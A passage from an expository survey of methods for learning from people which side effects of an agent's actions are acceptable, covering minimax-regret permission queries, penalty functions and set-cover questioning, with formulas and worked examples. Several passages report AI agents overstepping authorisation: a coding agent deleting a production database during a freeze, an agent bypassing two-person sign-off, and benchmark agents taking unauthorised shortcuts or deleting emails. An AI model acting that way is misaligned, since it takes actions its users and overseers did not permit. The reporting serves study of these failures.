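# Learning which side effects matter from human queries, feedback and demonstrations

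## The problem and the terms used to describe it

An artificial agent that carries out a task usually also changes its environment in ways that are not part of the task. These changes are called *side effects*. Some are harmless, a few are welcome, and others annoy or injure people. The task description seldom gives the agent enough information to tell these apart, so researchers have worked on ways for an agent to learn from people which side effects matter to them.

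In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh describe a robot whose user tells it to turn off a switch as quickly as it safely can. The quickest route would dirty a clean carpet. On a second route, the robot would have to push a box aside and open a closed door. A third route avoids the boxes but still goes through the door. The user knows whether the boxes hold anything fragile, but the robot does not. The robot can infer from the task that it may change its own position and the state of the switch, but nobody has told it whether it may dirty the carpet, move the boxes or open the door.

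### Why people leave things out

The user in this story was not careless. People lack the time and patience to go through everything an agent might touch, and they cannot foresee which items will matter. They also tend to assume the agent has common sense. Anyone who lives with a cat knows that an open door lets it out, so they do not think to mention the door.

Designers who write down a formal objective have the same problem. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) note that an objective about one aspect of a large environment implies indifference to all the others. If a robot is rewarded only for moving a box across a room, it will probably knock over a vase of water that stands in its way. The designer can add a penalty for knocking over the vase, but the robot might still short out a socket or damage a wall, and it may not be feasible to list every such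 disruption. The designer wanted something closer to doing the task "subject to common-sense constraints on the environment", but nobody has a formula for those constraints.

Testing before release does not reveal every side effect either. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) gives three reasons why an agent may start work without knowing about its side effects: they are hard to identify in advance, the agent may work in a different environment from the one it was tested in, and preferences vary between individuals and cultures. In one of the paper's examples, a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea locked onto the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor, a problem discovered only after people in Asia were using the machines. In another, a vacuum cleaner in Florida ran over animal faeces and kept cleaning, spreading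 them around the house. Both machines were doing their job correctly according to their models of the world.

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 695 documented failures in the interaction between people and AI agents. In one, from July 2025, a coding agent made by the company Replit deleted a founder's production database during a freeze on changes. In another from the same year, Amazon's Kiro agent, assigned to fix a bug, bypassed a two-person sign-off and took a cloud service offline in mainland China for roughly thirteen hours. The freeze was an explicit prohibition, so the Replit agent disobeyed an instruction rather than misjudging an unstated preference. In the Kiro case, the agent could have put questions to the engineer who assigned the task, but it had no contact with the people who lost the service.

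### States, policies and penalties

Much of the research describes the agent's situation as a *Markov decision process* (MDP), a model of sequential choice that consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. A state describes the world at one moment. When the agent takes an action, the transition probabilities give the chance of each possible next state, and the reward is a number that scores the action. A *feature* is one variable in a state, such as whether a door is open, and an MDP whose states consist of features is a *factored* MDP. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Planning means looking for the policy with the highest expected total reward.

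*Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) gives the example of a robot that has to push a box across a room as fast as possible. A rug covers part of the floor. The features are the robot's two coordinates, whether it is pushing the box, and the type of surface under it. Each move takes one unit of time. Suppose the straight route takes six moves, two of them with the box on the rug, and the route around the rug takes ten. A robot that considers only time will always push the box over the rug.

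The agent lacks a *penalty function*, which assigns each state and action a penalty for its side effects, separate from the task reward. In their experiments, the researchers set the penalty at 5 for a mild side effect and 10 for a severe one. If dirt on this rug counts as mild, the straight route takes six moves and has a total penalty of 10, while the way round takes ten moves and has no penalty. The researchers keep the two numbers separate, although adding them would be simpler, because time and cleaning costs come in different units and because changing the agent's task reward may spoil a model that already works. Separate numbers also make it clear that the choice depends on whether the user will accept four extra moves to keep the rug clean.

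The penalty function can use only features in the state description. If the description left out the surface type, the robot could learn at most that pushing boxes is sometimes bad.

### Which side effects are negative

A *negative side effect* is one that the people concerned do not want. Saisubramanian and colleagues (2022) define the term slightly more narrowly, as undesired, unmodelled effects of an agent's actions that occur in addition to the intended ones. Whether an effect is undesired depends on the person, so their formal penalty includes a parameter for the user's tolerance, and the same dirty rug can incur a larger penalty in one house than in another.

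"Unmodelled" covers two cases. An agent's model may leave out the rug altogether, or it may include the rug and correctly predict the dirt but lack the information that somebody minds. The robot on its way to the switch is in the second case, because its model correctly predicts what its wheels will do to the rug. Saisubramanian and colleagues make the same point in their 2020 overview with a robot that can observe the scratch it has made on a wall but has no information that the scratch is undesirable. Asking people helps directly in the second case, but it helps in the first only if the agent can also expand its model of the world.

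Side effects differ in whether the agent could have done its task without them. Let $N(\zeta, E)$ be the probability that a negative side effect occurs when the agent goes through the sequence of states and actions $\zeta$ in the environment $E$. The side effect is *avoidable* in $E$ if some policy completes the task with $N(\zeta, E) = 0$ for every sequence $\zeta$ that the policy can produce. Otherwise it is *unavoidable*.

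Under this definition, a side effect counts as avoidable no matter how inefficient the alternative is. The dirt is avoidable even if the detour around the rug takes ten times as long, although the user might well prefer the dirt. Avoidability also depends on which actions the agent has. In the 2020 overview's example, a self-driving car splashes pedestrians when it drives through puddles, and the splashing is unavoidable if every road to the destination has puddles. In the 2022 driving simulation, splashing is always avoidable because the car can slow down.

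Agents often cause side effects that they could have avoided. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) ran agents built on 13 large language models through 648 test cases. Each case offered a permitted way to finish and a tempting shortcut that went beyond what the user had authorised. The most capable models overstepped at rates from 0.43 to 0.61. The researchers designed the cases to tempt the agents, so these rates are a poor guide to how often agents overstep in ordinary use. But for 86.18% of the tasks, at least one run succeeded without overstepping, so at least one current system could complete the task by the permitted route.

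The overview also distinguishes side effects by severity, from mild ones, which people can largely ignore, to safety-critical ones, such as a self-driving car's failure to detect a construction worker's hand gestures. Developers typically respond to a safety-critical failure by redesigning the system and testing it again before reusing it. The overview conjectures that many side effects lie in between, like the splashed pedestrians, which need attention but don't justify taking the car off the road. Learning from people is mainly meant for this middle range. Severity matters most when a side effect is unavoidable, because the agent then has to choose the lesser harm. It can't do that if people only label each harm "acceptable" or "unacceptable", since two harms with the same label may differ in severity.

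The earlier paper *Minimizing the Negative Side Effects of Planning with Reduced Models* (Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2019) classified side effects by reversibility, severity, avoidability and observability. The overview added how often a side effect occurs, whether an action always causes it or only sometimes does, and whether it stops the agent from finishing its task. Of all these properties, reversibility matters most to how an agent should learn. Marking a wall is reversible because somebody can repaint it, unlike breaking a vase.

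### Forbidden by default or allowed by default

People will leave something out no matter how much they tell an agent, so the agent needs a rule for handling whatever nobody has mentioned. The methods use different rules for this.

Zhang and colleagues sort features into those the agent knows it may change (*free*), those it knows it must not change (*locked*) and those it has not been told about (*unknown*). The agent treats every unknown feature as locked until the user permits a change. The 2022 method of Saisubramanian and colleagues instead allows changes by default. The agent starts with the best policy for its task and no knowledge of its side effects, then revises the policy after people give it feedback.

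An agent that forbids by default will refuse to make changes that nobody would have minded. The robot may find no permitted route to the switch, or only a roundabout one that seems needlessly slow to the user. It can ask for permission, but asking about every unknown feature would be too tedious for the user. Nothing gets broken, though, and if the robot stops and reports that it has no permitted route, the user can at least see the mistake.

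An agent that assumes side effects are allowed by default makes the opposite mistake and causes harm that a question would have prevented. The rug may be dirty before anyone objects, and someone has to notice the dirt to object. People can give feedback earlier by approving or rejecting actions in advance, demonstrating the task, or letting the agent practise in a simulator. But the agent still has to guess about situations the feedback did not cover, and if it wrongly guesses that a change is harmless, it goes ahead. The researchers therefore restrict the method to side effects that are undesirable but not safety-critical.

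There is a general argument for forbidding side effects that nobody has discussed. Amodei and colleagues expect side effects to be negative on average, because the existing state of an environment may already reflect what people prefer, and disruption moves it away from that state. Computer security designers follow a similar rule when they refuse access unless somebody has granted it. The argument is weaker in larger environments, such as a busy house or a large code base, where almost any useful action changes something that nobody has discussed. An agent that must wait for permission each time is of little use there. It therefore makes sense to forbid changes that nobody can undo and allow those that are easy to repair.

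Even harmless changes can be unwelcome if the user meant to decide the matter personally. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) give the example of a woman who asks an agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete. The agent makes its suggestions, but it also archives several threads and deletes a few promotions. She loses nothing important, but the agent has made a decision she had kept for herself. Across 6,864 runs on 286 tasks, agents did something outside their authorisation in 19.2% of runs. The rate was 14.0% when the agent consulted the user before completing the task and 21.6% when it did not. A simulated user was available throughout and would have refused any out-of-scope action the agent proposed. Because the agents chose when to consult, the figures do not prove that consulting improved their behaviour, and part of the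 gap may reflect differences between models or tasks.

Another family of methods penalises change in general, without asking people which changes matter. These methods measure how far the environment has moved from a baseline, such as its starting state. Because the penalty doesn't depend on people's preferences, it also applies to changes they want, even though, as Amodei and colleagues point out, there is no need to avoid a side effect that everyone likes.

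Methods that consult people use several kinds of input. People can answer questions about particular features or list permitted changes. They can approve or reject single actions, correct the agent while it works, or show it how to do the task. They can also say in ordinary language what the agent must not do. Some methods infer preferences from how people have already arranged their surroundings, and others use a language model's judgment in place of a person's.

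## Asking one question about which features may change

Suppose the robot on its way to the switch can interrupt its user once. It can name a few features, and the user says whether the robot may change each one. Zhang and colleagues worked out which features the robot should name to make the interruption useful. The best choice depends on what the robot would do after each possible reply, so their method begins with planning.

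### Planning within the permissions

The robot's free, locked and unknown features form the sets $\Phi_F$, $\Phi_L$ and $\Phi_?$. "Locked" means only that the feature must keep its value, so an open door can be a locked feature. The user has no unknown set because the user knows whether each feature is free or locked. Zhang and colleagues assume that the robot's knowledge is incomplete but correct, so the user agrees with the robot about every feature it counts as free or locked.

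Let $S_\Phi$ be the set of states in which at least one feature in $\Phi$ differs from its initial value. Until the user replies, the robot must stay out of $S_{\Phi_L \cup \Phi_?}$. The safely-optimal policy is the best policy that does so.

Zhang and colleagues find this policy by linear programming, a standard technique for maximising a sum under linear constraints. The unknown quantities are *occupancy measures*. For each state $s$ and action $a$, the occupancy measure $x(s,a)$ is the expected number of times the robot takes that action in that state, with later visits counting for less according to a discount factor $\gamma$. The program is:

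$$\max_x \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\, r(s,a)$$

subject to

$$\sum_{a'} x(s',a') = \gamma \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\, T(s' \mid s,a) + \delta(s',s_0) \quad \text{for every state } s'$$

$$x(s,a) = 0 \quad \text{for every } s \in S_{\Phi_L \cup \Phi_?} \text{ and every action } a$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $T$ gives the transition probabilities, $s_0$ is the starting state, and $\delta(s',s_0)$ is 1 if $s'$ is the starting state and 0 otherwise. The first line adds up the reward over all visits. Under the first constraint, the robot can act in a state only as often as it starts or arrives there. The second constraint sets the visits to every forbidden state to zero. To turn the solution into a policy, the robot divides each $x(s,a)$ by the total over all actions in $s$, which gives the probability of choosing $a$ in $s$.

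The second constraint is absolute, so the robot could not take a shortcut that had a one-in-a-million chance of tipping over a box, however much time it saved. In a follow-up paper, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020) mention a softer version for worlds that involve chance, which puts an upper limit on visits to forbidden states, though somebody would have to choose that limit.

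### Which features are worth asking about

In the switch domain, the robot does not know whether it may change the carpet, three boxes and three doors. Asking about box 3 would not help, because no good route goes near it and the robot would leave it alone even with permission to move it. To find the features worth asking about, Zhang and colleagues consider every way of dividing the unknown features into locked and free. Each division has a best policy, which they call a *dominating policy*. An unknown feature is *relevant* if at least one dominating policy changes it.

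The robot has four dominating policies here. From best to worst, they are to cross the carpet, to move box 1 and open door 2, to move box 2 and open door 2, and to walk around all the boxes and open only door 2. The relevant features are therefore the carpet, box 1, box 2 and door 2.

Seven unknown features can be split into locked and free in 128 ways, and each extra feature doubles the number. The algorithm DomPolicies avoids checking them all by building a list of relevant features as it finds policies. It first solves the linear program with every unknown feature free and gets the carpet route, so it adds the carpet to the list. Next it locks the carpet and gets the route through box 1 and door 2, which adds those two features. Locking the carpet and box 1 gives the route through box 2, and locking the carpet and both boxes gives the route through door 2 alone. The algorithm works through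 the subsets of its growing list, smallest first, and stops when none are left.

It can also skip many of these subsets. After each solution it records the features $L$ that it had locked and the unknown features $R$ that the resulting policy changed. When it reaches a new subset $\Phi$, it looks for a record with

$$L \subseteq \Phi \quad \text{and} \quad \Phi \cap R = \emptyset$$

If there is one, the new case locks at least everything the old case did, but nothing that the old policy changes. The old policy is still available, and extra restrictions cannot create a better one, so the algorithm moves on.

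In the switch domain, this rule removes 11 of the 16 subsets of the four relevant features. Seven leave the carpet free, so the carpet route remains the best. One locks the carpet and box 2, which does not affect the route through box 1. The other three lock the carpet, door 2 and one or both boxes, but locking just the carpet and door 2 already rules out every route above. That leaves five linear programs to solve.

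Zhang and colleagues prove that DomPolicies finds every dominating policy by showing that it finds the best policy for any set of locked features. Some features in the set may be on the algorithm's final list, and others may not. The algorithm has already found the best policy with only the set's listed features locked. That policy changes none of the set's other features, because any feature it changed would be on the list. It is therefore also the best policy with the whole set locked.

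In the worst case, the number of linear programs is still $2^n$ for $n$ relevant features. The method saves computation when relevant features are far fewer than unknown ones, as they were in the researchers' tests. It would save less in a cluttered house where most objects lie on some plausible route.

### Measuring the regret of a question

The robot could ask about all four relevant features, but Zhang and colleagues limit the question to $k$ of them to reduce the user's effort further. They assume the robot already has a safe policy and is searching for a better one.

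Let $\Phi_q$ be the features in the question and $\Phi_c$ the unknown features that the user would in fact let the robot change. After the reply, the robot has permission for the features that are in both sets. It still has to leave the others alone, including any that the user would gladly have allowed if asked. The *post-response utility* of the question is the value of the best policy that the robot can then follow:

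$$u(\Phi_q,\Phi_c) = \max_{\pi \in \Pi_{\Phi_? \setminus (\Phi_q \cap \Phi_c)}} V^\pi$$

$V^\pi$ is the expected total reward of the policy $\pi$, and $\Pi_\Phi$ is the set of policies that change neither the features in $\Phi$ nor any locked feature.

The robot does not know $\Phi_c$, so it cannot simply choose the question with the highest utility. It can work out how much it might lose by asking one question when another would have served it better. For two questions $\Phi_q$ and $\Phi_{q'}$, the *pairwise maximum regret* is the largest advantage that the second could have over the first under any set of permissions:

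$$PMR(\Phi_q,\Phi_{q'}) = \max_{\Phi_c \subseteq \Phi_?} \big[\, u(\Phi_{q'},\Phi_c) - u(\Phi_q,\Phi_c) \,\big]$$

The *maximum regret* $MR(\Phi_q)$ is the highest value of this quantity over all rival questions about $k$ relevant features. The *minimax-regret query* is whichever question about $k$ relevant features has the lowest maximum regret.

Zhang and colleagues explain the calculation as a contest with an imaginary adversary, who sees the robot's question and then picks the rival question and the permissions that make it look worst. The adversary gains nothing by freeing a feature that the rival question leaves out. The choice therefore comes down to a single dominating policy $\pi'$ that changes at most $k$ unknown features:

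$$MR(\Phi_q) = \max_{\pi' \in \Gamma:\, |\Phi_{rel}(\pi')| \le k} \Big( V^{\pi'} - \max_{\pi \in \Pi_{\Phi_? \setminus (\Phi_q \cap \Phi_{rel}(\pi'))}} V^\pi \Big)$$

$\Gamma$ is the set of dominating policies and $\Phi_{rel}(\pi')$ the set of unknown features that $\pi'$ changes. DomPolicies has already produced both.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the robot knows a long detour that changes nothing it shouldn't and is worth 0. Crossing the carpet is worth 10, moving box 1 and opening door 2 is worth 8, moving box 2 and opening door 2 is worth 7, and opening door 2 alone is worth 5. The robot may ask about two features. Each middle column of the table covers the case where the user would allow only the changes named in its heading, and each entry in it is the value the robot loses by having asked the question on the left.

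| Question | Carpet (10) | Box 1 and door 2 (8) | Box 2 and door 2 (7) | Door 2 (5) | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpet, door 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 | **3** |
| Carpet, box 1 | 0 | 8 | 7 | 5 | **8** |
| Carpet, box 2 | 0 | 8 | 7 | 5 | **8** |
| Box 1, door 2 | 10 | 0 | 2 | 0 | **10** |
| Box 2, door 2 | 10 | 3 | 0 | 0 | **10** |
| Box 1, box 2 | 10 | 8 | 7 | 5 | **10** |

The robot should ask about the carpet and door 2. In the worst case, the carpet is locked while box 1 and door 2 are free. The robot then learns that it may open door 2 and takes the route worth 5, although asking about box 1 and door 2 would have let it take the route worth 8. Asking about the carpet and box 1 is worse, even though these features belong to the two best routes. If the carpet is locked, the robot has to take the detour, because permission to move box 1 is useless without permission to open door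 2.

Regret compares a question only with others of the same length. If every improvement on the detour required permission to change two features and the robot could ask about only one, every question would have a maximum regret of zero even though none would help.

The criterion also ignores how likely each reply is. Suppose the user allows a dirty carpet with probability 0.1 and every other change with probability 0.9. Asking about the carpet and door 2 then yields about 5.1 on average, while asking about box 1 and door 2 yields about 6.9. A robot with good estimates of these probabilities would do better to use them. Minimax regret makes most sense when the robot has no such estimates, as in an unfamiliar house, and the user wants a limit on the loss.

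### Where the regret criterion comes from

Zhang and colleagues took the criterion from work on a related problem, in which the user's rewards are uncertain. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2009) traces minimax regret to the statistician Leonard Savage, who suggested it in the 1950s without endorsing it. In the paper's setting, the system knows only upper and lower bounds on the reward for each action in each state. A policy's regret is the most it could fall short of the best policy under any rewards within those bounds.

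The system narrows the bounds by asking yes-or-no questions of the form "is this reward at least $b$?". It asks mostly about rewards that are still very uncertain, for actions that its current policy or the adversary's takes often. On random problems with 50 uncertain rewards, it needed fewer than 100 questions on average to bring the maximum regret to zero. In a simulated problem of allocating resources to servers, with 900 state-action pairs, regret fell almost to zero after the system had asked about only 12% of them.

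Most earlier work on uncertain MDPs had used *maximin*, which picks the option with the best worst case. Regan and Boutilier found that it led to cautious policies and poorly aimed questions. The maximin version of their system asked about 68% of the combinations in the server problem. For the switch robot, maximin would be useless. Whatever the robot asks, in the worst case the user refuses everything and the robot has to take the detour, so every question scores 0. Regret distinguishes between the questions because it also measures what the robot would miss if the user allowed more changes.

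In a later paper, *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, Regan and Boutilier (2010) defined pairwise maximum regret between two policies. They also showed that the adversary need only consider *nondominated* policies, those that are optimal for at least one of the possible reward functions. Dominating policies apply the same idea to permissions instead of rewards. Zhang and colleagues compared questions instead of policies, and their questions are about which features may change, so users don't have to assign a numerical value to a clean carpet. Regan and Boutilier note that people find it extremely hard to express the strength of their preferences precisely.

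The earlier work also suggests that computing time may be a problem. On problems with 64 states, the average number of nondominated policies rose from about 10 when the rewards had four dimensions to 6,116 when they had eight. In *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, Regan and Boutilier concede that the set of nondominated policies is generally too large for the method to achieve its full time savings. Permissions are simpler than rewards because each has only two possible values, but the number of dominating policies can still grow exponentially with the number of relevant features.

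### Finding the best question without trying them all

With four relevant features and $k = 2$ there are six questions to compare, but with 20 relevant features and $k = 5$ there are 15,504. The algorithm MMRQ-$k$ (for "minimax-regret query") uses two theorems to reduce the work.

One theorem gives a condition under which a set of at least $k$ relevant features is *sufficient*, meaning that the best $k$-feature question within the set is also the best overall. The condition is that, for every $k$-feature question within the set, the adversary's policy changes no relevant feature outside the set. A feature outside the set could improve the question only by protecting the robot against an adversary policy that changes that feature, and none of these policies does.

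The other theorem, on *query dominance*, lets the robot reject a question without calculating its regret. Suppose the robot has evaluated one question and knows which policy the adversary would use against it. If the only features a second question covers that this policy needs were already in the first, the second gives no better protection against the policy. Its maximum regret must be at least as high as the first question's, so the robot can discard it.

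MMRQ-$k$ starts with one question and puts its features in a pool. It calculates the question's maximum regret and adds to the pool the features that the adversary's policy changes. It then forms another $k$-feature question from the pool, rejects it if an earlier question dominates it, and otherwise evaluates it the same way. When the algorithm has checked every $k$-feature question in the pool, the pool is a sufficient set, and the algorithm returns the best question it has evaluated.

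In the illustrative example, suppose the algorithm starts with the question about the carpet and door 2. The adversary replies with the policy that moves box 1 and opens door 2, so box 1 enters the pool. Two more questions are now possible. The adversary answers the one about the carpet and box 1 with the same policy as before, and the one about box 1 and door 2 with the carpet route. Neither reply adds a feature, so the algorithm stops after three of the six questions, without considering box 2. If it had reached the question about the carpet and box 2, it could have rejected that question by dominance, because the question covers neither of the changes in the adversary's first policy.

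How much this saves depends on the layout. Zhang and colleagues describe one layout with $n$ carpets where, for $k = 2$, the algorithm needs to look at only three carpets, and another where it has to evaluate every pair.

### How well the chosen questions performed

Zhang and colleagues tested the method in a simulated office of 6 by 6 cells. The robot starts in the bottom left corner, the switch is in the top right, and the robot can move north, east or northeast. In each of 1,500 trials, they placed 10 clean carpets at random. The robot receives no penalty for crossing a carpet and a random penalty between 0 and 1 for each bare cell, so it generally prefers the carpets. It does not know which ones it may dirty. The left column and the top row never have carpets, so there is always a safe route. Before it moves, the robot asks one question about $k$ carpets.

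The researchers compared MMRQ-$k$ with a brute-force search through all questions about relevant features, with two kinds of random question (one drawn from the relevant carpets and one from all the unknown carpets), and with asking nothing. They also compared it with *Chain of Adversaries*, a fast greedy method adapted from Viappiani and Boutilier's work on recommender systems. This method starts with an empty question, finds the policy that an adversary would use against it, adds the features that this policy changes, and repeats until the question is full.

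The greedy method can fill the question before it reaches a more useful feature. In their slides, Zhang and colleagues give an example with three carpets and $k = 2$. The best route crosses carpets 1 and 2, so the greedy method asks about those two. If the user refuses both but would have allowed carpet 3, the robot misses a saving of 10. Asking about carpets 1 and 3 would have limited the maximum regret to 1.

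The experiments compared the methods by normalised maximum regret, where the best possible question scores 0 and one that gives the robot no useful information scores 1. MMRQ-$k$ matched the brute-force search in every case, as the theorems guarantee, and took far less time as $k$ grew. Chain of Adversaries was faster still and often found the best features for small $k$, but its questions got worse as $k$ increased.

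The advantage of MMRQ-$k$ was largest when there were many relevant carpets and the question could cover only some of them. Among the settings plotted by number of relevant carpets, the gap was widest with 10 relevant carpets and $k = 4$, which allows 210 possible questions. The gap vanished when $k$ approached the total number of unknown carpets, because any question then covers nearly all of them. When there were fewer relevant carpets than $k$, every method that used DomPolicies to find the relevant carpets did equally well, including the random one, because a single question could cover them all.

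These scores measure the quantity that MMRQ-$k$ minimises, so no other method could have scored better. A fairer measure is the average regret when the user allows each change with some probability $p$. Zhang and colleagues report that MMRQ-$k$ also beat the greedy method on this measure, except when $p was very low or close to 1. When $p$ was very low, questions rarely helped, whatever their content. When $p$ was close to 1, the greedy method's optimistic assumptions were usually right, and it did about as well as MMRQ-$k$. Every carpet had the same probability in this model, which leaves out cases like the one above, where the user is strict about carpets and relaxed about boxes. The answers were simulated, so the experiment did not test how people cope with such questions.

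### Doors that must be closed again

A user who doesn't want a door left open may not mind the robot opening it for a moment. Zhang and colleagues therefore consider *revertible* features, which the robot may change as long as it restores them by the end of the task. The robot can now ask whether it must leave door 2 alone and, separately, whether it must close the door after opening it.

When a query can include two items, Chain of Adversaries uses both to check whether the robot may go through the door and leave it open. MMRQ-$k$ uses them to check whether door 2 and the carpet are locked. Closing a door takes the robot only one extra step, so permission to leave it open would help little, while permission to cross the carpet could help a lot.

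Finer distinctions make planning harder. DomPolicies may have to consider every relevant combination of feature values, and in the worst case there are as many combinations as states. The researchers suggest several shortcuts. The robot could treat a door as revertible even if the robot may sometimes leave it open, or skip policies that need more permissions than it can ask for. If it knows that the same rule applies to all boxes, it could ask about just one.

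Shortcuts of this kind affect which question the robot asks, and a poor question wastes the user's time without making the robot less safe. Approximating the final plan, however, could make the robot unsafe. Linear programming may be intractable for a large MDP, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the approximate methods that can handle it may not guarantee safety. Guaranteeing safety in a large environment therefore requires another way to keep the final plan out of forbidden states.

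### What the method takes for granted

The robot needs a complete list of features, and the user has to understand them. The linear program protects only the features on the list. If nobody included the cat's water bowl, the robot can knock it over without violating any constraint, and it will never ask about it. The features also need the right level of detail. Any difference from the initial value counts as a change, so moving a box a centimetre is as forbidden as moving it across the room unless the designer has described boxes more finely. Whitelists of object changes avoid some of this preparation but have other difficulties.

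Permissions are assumed to be independent, so the robot learns nothing about box 2 from an answer about box 1. In a real house, this often makes the robot ask more questions than it needs to. The assumption is a more serious problem when two changes are harmless separately but harmful together. Zhang and colleagues mention a user who is happy to leave interior doors open as long as the exterior doors stay closed. Such a user might consider each door separately and agree to leaving door 2 open and to leaving door 3 open. The robot could then leave both open and let the cat out.

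The answers also have to be right. A mistaken "no" slows the robot down somewhat, but a mistaken "yes" permanently adds the feature to the free set, and the robot will change it whenever that is convenient. Regan and Boutilier (2009) left noisy answers to future work. *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2010) analyses error-prone answers and gives worst-case guarantees, but for questions that ask a person to choose among options. A robot that asks for permission could at least repeat the question before doing anything irreversible.

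The robot's model of the world must also be correct. If the model leaves out scratches on the floor beneath a rug, the robot could scratch the floor even when it has permission to cross the rug. The follow-up paper states a further assumption, that features keep their values unless the robot changes them. If somebody else opened door 3 while the robot was working, every later state would count as forbidden.

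Finally, the robot must have a safe policy before it asks anything, because the regret calculation compares each question with what the robot could do without asking. In the experiment, the carpet-free column and row gave the robot a safe route to the switch. If every route crosses a feature that the robot doesn't know it may change, it needs a different method, which Zhang and colleagues provided in 2020.

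## Asking until a safe plan is found or ruled out

In the 2020 method of Zhang and colleagues, the robot starts without a safe policy. It asks about one feature at a time, and the user says whether that feature is free or locked. The robot chooses each question based on the answers so far, and it stops when it has found a safe policy or proved that none exists.

A robot that never moved would change nothing, so the researchers add a constraint to the linear program that requires the robot to do its job. The occupancy measures of the goal states, here the states in which the switch is off, must add up to at least a threshold $\delta_G$. Since later visits count for less, the threshold also limits how long the robot may take.

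Unlike the single-question method, this one uses probabilities. The robot starts with a probability $p_F(\phi)$ that each unknown feature $\phi$ is free and a probability $p_L(\phi) = 1 - p_F(\phi)$ that it is locked. It treats the features as independent and tries to minimize the expected number of questions. If the probabilities are wrong, the user may have to answer more questions than necessary, but the robot is no less safe, because it changes an unknown feature only after the user has said yes.

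### Two lists to work through

In the 2020 version of the switch domain, the robot has three dominating policies, each a different route: cross the carpet, move box 1 and open door 2, or move box 2 and open door 2. The robot has a safe policy once the user has freed everything on one route. It can give up once every route contains a locked feature, for instance when the carpet and door 2 are both locked.

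The list of routes is good for measuring progress towards ruling out a safe policy, since each locked feature rules out every route that needs it. To measure progress towards finding a safe policy, Zhang and colleagues adapt the *irreducible infeasible set* (IIS) from linear programming. An IIS is a set of unknown features that together block every route if they are all locked, but some route is open if at least one of them is free and everything outside the set is free too. The switch domain has two IISs, {carpet, door 2} and {carpet, box 1, box 2}.

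A safe policy exists once every IIS contains a feature known to be free. If the robot did not yet have a fully permitted route, every route would contain a feature that is locked or still unknown. Together those features would block all the routes, so they would include an IIS with no free feature.

Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the list of routes, each written as the set of unknown features it changes, and $\mathcal{I}$ the list of IISs. With $\Phi_F$ and $\Phi_L$ as the features now known to be free and locked, the robot stops when one of these conditions holds:

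$$\text{safe policy found:} \quad \Phi_F \cap \Phi \neq \emptyset \ \text{ for every } \Phi \in \mathcal{I}$$

$$\text{none exists:} \quad \Phi_L \cap \Phi \neq \emptyset \ \text{ for every } \Phi \in \mathcal{D}$$

Both are set-cover problems, where the goal is to find a few items such that every set on a list contains at least one of them. The robot can't simply pick the items it wants, because the user decides whether a feature is free or locked. If the user answers "free", the robot crosses off every IIS containing the feature and deletes the feature from the remaining routes. If the user answers "locked", it crosses off every route containing the feature and deletes the feature from the remaining IISs.

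### Why the likeliest route can be a bad place to start

Zhang and colleagues show that an obvious strategy can waste questions. The strategy finds the route most likely to be permitted and asks about the feature on it that is most likely to be free. In their example, one route needs features 1 and 2, and the other needs features 1 and 3. Feature 1 is free with probability 0.5, and features 2 and 3 are each free with probability 0.6.

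Both routes have a probability of 0.3, so the strategy can start with a question about either feature 2 or feature 3. The table uses feature 2 and compares this order with asking about feature 1 first.

| First question | Answers | Probability | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 1 locked | 0.5 | 1 |
| Feature 1 | 1 free, 2 free | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 | 2 |
| Feature 1 | 1 free, 2 locked, then either answer about 3 | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 | 3 |
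| Feature 2 | 2 free, then either answer about 1 | 0.6 | 2 |
| Feature 2 | 2 locked, 3 locked | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 | 2 |
| Feature 2 | 2 locked, 3 free, then either answer about 1 | 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 | 3 |

Starting with feature 1 takes $0.5 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 2 + 0.2 \times 3 = 1.7$ questions on average. Starting with feature 2 takes $0.6 \times 2 + 0.16 \times 2 + 0.24 \times 3 = 2.24$. Feature 1 is the better one to ask about first, even though the user is more likely to refuse it, because a refusal ends the questioning at once.

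### Infeasible sets that the shortcut misses

Zhang and colleagues compute the IISs from the routes with a formula that keeps every set of relevant features sharing exactly one feature with each route:

$$\mathcal{I} = \{\Phi \subseteq \Phi_{rel} : |\Phi \cap \Phi'| = 1 \ \text{ for every } \Phi' \in \mathcal{D}\}$$

This is stricter than their definition, under which the IISs are the minimal sets that share *at least* one feature with each route. Every set the formula returns fits the definition, because each of its features is the only one in the set that blocks some route. But the formula misses any IIS that shares more than one feature with a route.

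Suppose three routes need {1,2}, {2,3} and {1,3}. Locking any two features blocks all three routes, so the IISs are again {1,2}, {2,3} and {1,3}. Each of these shares two features with one of the routes, and the formula returns an empty list. The set-cover version of the algorithm treats an empty list as proof that a safe policy exists, so it would stop before asking anything. The linear program would then fail to find a policy, so the robot would do no damage. But the user would not learn whether a safe policy exists, which two or three questions could have settled.

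A correct implementation can instead compute all the minimal blocking sets, or solve the linear program after each answer to check whether it can stop.

### Two rules for choosing the next question

The best order of questions is hard to compute. Allen, Hellerstein and colleagues (2013) studied a general form of this problem in *Evaluation of DNF Formulas*, where a statement is true if all the conditions in at least one group hold, and each condition takes a test to check. They proved that finding the order of tests that takes the least effort is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm is known for large cases. This holds even if every test takes the same effort and no group has more than two conditions.

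Zhang and colleagues therefore choose one question at a time with a heuristic. Let $\mathcal{I}[\phi]$ and $\mathcal{D}[\phi]$ be the sets on each list that contain $\phi$. The *set-cover heuristic* picks the feature with the highest score:

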